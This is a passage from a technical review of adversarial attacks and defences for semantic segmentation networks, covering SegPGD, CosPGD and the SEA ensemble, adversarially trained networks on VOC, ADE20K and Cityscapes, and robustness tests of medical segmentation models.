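Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correctly classified pixels count. By the last step λ is almost ½, so correctly and wrongly classified pixels count almost equally. Dense adversary generation, the 2017 attack, in effect keeps λ at zero throughout. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can become correctly classified again.

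Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) argue in *CosPGD* that a pixel's weight in SegPGD jumps when its predicted label changes, which makes the gradient unstable, and that the weighting fades as the attack finishes. Their attack multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. This similarity is the probability of the correct class divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector, so the weight falls smoothly as the prediction gets worse.

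### A four-pixel example

Suppose a network assigns each of four pixels to one of two classes. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 at pixel A and 0.6 at B, so it labels both correctly. At C and D the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05, so it already mislabels both. Suppose also that raising one input value by one unit lowers the correct class's logit, relative to the other class's, by 1 at A and B but raises it by 1 at C and D.

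The leads start at 0.85, 0.41, −2.20 and −2.94. Raising the input by one unit changes them to −0.15, −0.59, −1.20 and −1.94, so all four pixels are misclassified. Lowering it by one unit changes no labels. The table gives each pixel's contribution to the gradient for this input value. PGD under L∞ uses only the sign of the sum of these contributions.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | Total | Input moves |
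|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.30 | +0.40 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −1.15 | Down |
| SegPGD, first step | +0.30 | +0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.70 | Up |
| SegPGD, halfway (λ = 0.25) | +0.23 | +0.30 | −0.23 | −0.24 | +0.06 | Up |
| SegPGD, end (λ near 0.5) | +0.15 | +0.20 | −0.45 | −0.48 | −0.58 | Down |
| CosPGD, weights held constant | +0.28 | +0.33 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.46 | Up |
| Cross-entropy towards the wrong label | +0.70 | +0.60 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +1.15 | Up |

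Ordinary cross-entropy moves the input the wrong way, because C and D outweigh the two pixels that still need to change. SegPGD moves it the right way at first but reverses near the end. The last row shows a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for the wrong label. Its gradient is largest at pixels that are still classified correctly, so with two classes it needs no special weighting.

### An ensemble of attacks

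Croce and colleagues combine three losses in their Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). One is masked cross-entropy, which ignores misclassified pixels, as SegPGD does at its first step.

The second is a balanced version designed to lower mIoU. A class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, because false detections only reduce it. The balanced loss therefore divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. If sky covers 1,000 times as many pixels as traffic lights, each traffic-light pixel counts 1,000 times as much.

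The third loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. It compares each with their average and, unlike cross-entropy, has an upper limit. Its gradient fades to zero as p approaches zero, so badly wrong pixels lose their influence without a mask. In the four-pixel example, its total is +0.03, barely in the right direction. The fading gradient would be harmful in an attack on a classifier.

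SEA runs Auto-PGD for 300 steps with each loss. The first 90 steps use twice the permitted budget, the next 90 use one and a half times, and the last 120 use the permitted budget. Each time the budget shrinks, SEA projects the perturbation back within it. Croce and colleagues found that this worked better than running all 300 steps at the permitted budget or restarting three times. For pixel accuracy, SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image. The mIoU is computed over all the test images together, so the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. SEA searches for a good combination by switching the result for one image at a time.

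Published comparisons conflict on whether SegPGD or CosPGD is the stronger attack. On DeepLabv3, Agnihotri and colleagues reduced mIoU to 6.79% with PGD, 2.69% with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD, all in 100 steps at 8/255. In all 18 of Croce and colleagues' tests, SegPGD lowered pixel accuracy more than CosPGD. Croce and colleagues wrote their own versions of both attacks, and their CosPGD formula applies a sigmoid to each logit where Agnihotri and colleagues use a softmax. This could matter a great deal, because a wrong pixel with logits of 2 for the correct class and 4 for the other gets a weight of 0.13 with the softmax and 0.67 with the sigmoid.

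SEA beat both attacks in nearly every test. It also did far better on a robust network than ALMAProx, a 2023 attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that mislabels 99% of an image's pixels. At a budget of 32/255, ALMAProx failed on 77% of 160 images with 500 steps, while Auto-PGD with masked cross-entropy failed on none with 300. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, however, describes ALMAProx as a much stronger baseline than attacks adapted from classification.

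Croce and colleagues warn that, because SEA has no black-box attack, it may overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradients. This matters more for the architectural defences, which have rarely been tested with a strong black-box attack, than for adversarially trained networks.

### Early tests of architecture

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) was one of the first broad comparisons of segmentation architectures. It found that networks that process an image at several scales resisted several attacks better than others did. White-box perturbations made on these networks also transferred better to other networks. Adding a conditional random field, a final stage that encourages similar pixels to take the same label, helped against untargeted attacks and improved accuracy on clean images.

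Arnab and colleagues also found that perturbations transferred poorly when the image was rescaled or otherwise transformed, and Xie and colleagues found that they transferred poorly between different networks. According to Gu and colleagues, these results led people to believe that segmentation networks were inherently robust to transferred attacks. Their 2021 attack, designed to transfer, showed that this belief was wrong. The evidence for the advantage of multiscale networks dates from the same period and predates every attack in the four-pixel table except PGD, so the advantage needs testing again.

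### Adversarially trained networks that failed

The best-known early attempt to train a robust segmentation network was DDC-AT, published by Xu, Zhao and Jia in 2021. During training, it adds branches to the network and uses half clean and half perturbed images. The table gives results from successive tests at 8/255 on one DDC-AT network, a PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC.

| Tested by | Attack | mIoU |
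|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 28.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 10.5% |
| Croce and colleagues | SegPGD, 300 steps | 1.3% |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA | 0.0% |

The tests prepare the images slightly differently, but this can't explain a fall from 28.5% to zero. Even at 2/255, SEA left only 0.1%.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) attacked 22 adversarially trained networks with ten attacks each and kept the worst result for every image. The attacks included ALMAProx, dense adversary generation, an earlier version of SEA with four losses, and two new attacks. No attack worked best on every network.

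All the networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images fell to about zero on every measure. DDC-AT networks withstood perturbations of up to about 0.5 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, compared with 0.25 for ordinary networks. Both limits are below one full step, the smallest change an image file on that scale can store.

Gu and colleagues also proposed adversarial training with SegPGD, again on half-and-half batches. Their trained networks were not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with the published code, and these failed too. Gu and colleagues' strongest result on VOC with PSPNet, 19.2% mIoU under 100 steps of PGD, came from a network trained with seven attack steps, and nobody appears to have re-tested that exact network.

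Training only on perturbed images helped, but not always. When Croce and colleagues trained a network this way for 50 epochs with two attack steps per image, its pixel accuracy was 2.6% under perturbations of 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Using five steps raised the accuracy at 8/255 to 65.3%. The training attack therefore has to be strong enough to find harmful perturbations, and it has to be applied to enough of the training images.

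### Which pixels survive

Pixel accuracy makes some of these networks look more useful than they are. In the VOC validation images, 74% of pixels are background, so a program that labels everything as background gets 74% pixel accuracy, and no attack can change its output. Its mIoU is only about 3.5%, because it scores zero on the other 20 classes.

Halmosi and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on the foreground alone, and averaged mIoU in two ways. The usual class-wise method adds up each class's pixels over the whole test set before computing its IoU. The image-wise method averages the scores of individual images. Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100. If the attacked network finds 9,000 pixels of the first bird and none of the second, and labels no other pixels as bird, the class-wise IoU is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89, while the image-wise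 average is 0.45.

The table gives scores on clean VOC images and on VOC images attacked at 8/255. Croce and colleagues trained the UPerNet, which has a ConvNeXt backbone. Halmosi and colleagues trained the two PSPNets on perturbed images only.

| Network | Accuracy, all pixels | Accuracy, foreground | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet trained with PGD | 79.3% → 39.3% | 40.6% → 8.2% | 24.3% → 5.4% | 37.0% → 11.4% |
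| PSPNet trained with SegPGD | 79.1% → 46.2% | 38.5% → 9.1% | 23.3% → 5.9% | 36.1% → 13.3% |
| UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | 92.8% → 71.8% | 86.4% → 53.0% | 72.1% → 32.8% | 74.1% → 13.2% |

The pixels that the two PSPNets still label correctly under attack are mostly background. The UPerNet is clearly better, since it still labels more than half of the foreground pixels correctly. But its image-wise mIoU under attack is no higher than that of the SegPGD-trained PSPNet. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that it preserves large objects at the expense of small ones. In their example images, small birds disappear completely while a large bird mostly remains.

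The image-wise score probably exaggerates this a little. Its formula gives a class that isn't in the photograph an IoU of zero if the network assigns it even one pixel, so a low score can come from scattered false detections as well as from missed objects. Measuring the share of objects found at each size would separate these two causes.

### Starting from a robust backbone

A segmentation network usually starts from a classifier already trained on ImageNet, which becomes its backbone. Croce and colleagues replaced this with an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, then trained the whole segmentation network adversarially as before. On VOC, with a UPerNet and a small ConvNeXt backbone, this gave the following results at 8/255 under SEA:

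| Starting backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 50.2% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 44.1% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 65.3% | 28.2% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 71.7% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 71.5% | 35.1% |

On VOC with five attack steps, training six times as long from an ordinary backbone gives about the same result as starting from a robust one. The robust backbone therefore mainly saves time, and only if someone else has already done its adversarial training. It may help more on ADE20K, which is harder. Training for 32 epochs from a robust backbone gave 56.2% accuracy and 13.7% mIoU at 4/255, while 128 epochs from an ordinary one gave 52.2% and 12.8%.

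The next table gives results for networks with robust backbones, all trained at 4/255 with five attack steps.

| Data and network | Measure | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 90.6% | 81.5% | 50.6% | 12.9% |
| VOC, PSPNet with ResNet-50 | mIoU | 68.9% | 47.7% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | Accuracy | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
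| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | mIoU | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S | Accuracy | 93.1% | 89.1% | 71.0% | 27.6% |
| VOC, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-S | mIoU | 76.6% | 66.0% | 36.4% | 6.2% |
| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | Accuracy | 70.5% | 55.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| ADE20K, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T | mIoU | 31.7% | 17.2% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | Accuracy | 69.1% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
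| ADE20K, Segmenter with ViT-S | mIoU | 28.7% | 14.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

On ADE20K, a UPerNet with the larger ConvNeXt-S backbone scored slightly higher at 4/255 than either network in the table, with 56.8% accuracy and 17.9% mIoU. The VOC rows include Croce and colleagues' highest scores under attack on that dataset, and the smaller UPerNet had nearly the same accuracy and class-wise mIoU under Halmosi and colleagues' larger set of attacks. That network keeps most of its clean performance at 4/255. On clean VOC images, it scores only slightly lower than an ordinarily trained version, which reaches 93.4% accuracy and 77.2% mIoU. The gap is larger on ADE20K, where ordinary training gives 75.5% and 41.1%.

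The networks also pass a basic check for masked gradients. At 8/255, the robust Segmenter kept 63.1% accuracy against perturbations made on an adversarially trained Segmenter with an ordinary starting backbone, and 33.3% against the white-box attack. Accuracy also falls towards zero as the perturbation budget grows.

In Halmosi and colleagues' tests on Cityscapes street scenes, a PSPNet trained entirely on SegPGD images had the highest accuracy under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy was 69.8% and its class-wise mIoU was 20.3%. On clean images, its mIoU was 31.2%, less than half that of the ordinary network.

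Two newer attacks may be stronger than SEA on the networks in the table, which would lower their scores. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts with the pixels the network is least sure about and spreads to more confident ones. The paper reports that this attack is stronger than existing ones and that training with it improves robustness. *TsallisPGD* (2026) proposes another adaptive weighting of the gradient.

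### Does the context module matter?

Halmosi and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 with the same ResNet-50 backbone, data and procedure, so their results allow a nearly controlled comparison of the two context modules. DeepLabv3 gathers context with convolutions that sample positions at several spacings and with an average over the whole image. The table gives accuracy and class-wise mIoU at 8/255 after training only on perturbed images.

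| Data and training attack | PSPNet | DeepLabv3 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, PGD | 39.3% / 5.4% | 46.2% / 5.7% |
| VOC, SegPGD | 46.2% / 5.9% | 48.0% / 6.2% |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 51.5% / 16.4% | 48.4% / 15.7% |
| Cityscapes, SegPGD | 69.8% / 20.3% | 68.8% / 20.7% |

DeepLabv3 is slightly more accurate on VOC, and PSPNet is more accurate on Cityscapes. Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the choice between them makes no significant difference. Both use information from the whole image, so comparing them doesn't test whether global context helps. Changing the training attack from PGD to SegPGD had a larger effect, raising accuracy on Cityscapes by 18 to 20 points.

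A weak attack can also reverse the robustness ranking of two architectures. Agnihotri and colleagues found PSPNet more robust than DeepLabv3 on VOC with three steps of SegPGD. DeepLabv3 was more robust with five or more steps, so a researcher who tested only three would have credited the wrong module.

The ADE20K results offer a weaker comparison between a transformer and a convolutional network. Segmenter uses self-attention throughout and has 26 million parameters, while the UPerNet has 60 million. The two are about equally accurate at 4/255, but Segmenter is 6.9 points more accurate at 8/255, even though its backbone was less robust on ImageNet. Attention might contribute to this, but the backbones, decoders and optimisers all differ, and Segmenter's advantage in mIoU at 8/255 is only 0.4 points. The UPerNet's 21-point lead over PSPNet on VOC is also weak evidence about their decoders,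 because PSPNet's ResNet-50 had 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet before segmentation training, while the ConvNeXt-T had 49.5%.

None of these experiments adds or removes a non-local module while keeping everything else the same. They do show how much training affects the results, so any test of such a module would have to control for training.

### Medical images

Daza and colleagues tested medical segmentation networks to something close to AutoAttack's standard. AutoAttack is designed for models that return one set of class probabilities per image, while a segmentation network returns one for every position in a three-dimensional scan. Success also has to be defined, because a segmentation can be partly wrong. They adapted all four AutoAttack attacks, including the black-box Square Attack, and scored each scan by the worst of the four results. Their ensemble therefore covers the gap that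 SEA leaves, although it predates the weighted losses.

More recent medical work has turned to foundation models, large networks trained on varied data for many tasks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines whatever object a user indicates with a prompt, such as a point or a box. *Robust SAM* (2025) finds that perturbations that work across different kinds of prompt severely damage SAM's masks. Its defence uses singular value decomposition to adjust a small fraction of the parameters in SAM's convolutional layers. The paper cites medical uses of SAM, but its defence is for the general model.

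*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tests networks that take a written description along with the scan. It trains them to segment particular parts of the body, then attacks them with FGSM and PGD, which makes their masks less accurate. This is enough to show that the networks are vulnerable, but surviving the same two attacks would be much weaker evidence that a future network was robust.

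Two papers concern robustness to image corruption rather than to attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of SAM, with 40 kinds of corruption across eight types of medical imaging. Corruptions specific to one type of imaging caused the worst segmentation failures. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) tries to make MedSAM less sensitive to poor image quality. It notes that MedSAM was trained on 1.57 million pairs of images and masks, but that the images were all clean and tightly cropped, with box prompts. Corruptions like these matter in hospitals, but they aren't chosen to defeat a particular network, so a model could withstand all 40 and still fail under PGD.

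The medical tests of the architectural defences are also small. He et al. tested the context encoder on 123 X-rays, and Asgari Taghanaki et al. tested the radial basis mapping on 150 skin images. If an attack succeeded on only 1% of patients, a random sample of 123 patients would include none of them 29% of the time.

Binary masks, which separate one kind of region from the background, can hide other failures. Suppose a scan contains one lesion of 1,000 pixels and another of 50. If an attack removes only the smaller one from the predicted mask, the Dice score is still 2,000/2,050, or 0.98, although a doctor might miss a tumour. Halmosi and colleagues found this size bias in photographs, and an average Dice score for all lesions together can't reveal it.

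The attacks on the two defences had different weaknesses. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used dense adversary generation, which already ignores wrong pixels, but they ran it for only 10 or 30 steps. Gu and colleagues note that fooling a segmentation network can take more than 100. The attack by He and colleagues used a loss towards the inverted mask, the last row of the four-pixel table, so misclassified pixels can't explain why it did so little damage to the context encoder. SEA runs for longer and shrinks its budget as it goes, so it might still find harmful perturbations that their attack missed. Daza and colleagues' version of Square Attack would help to test whether the module masks its gradients.
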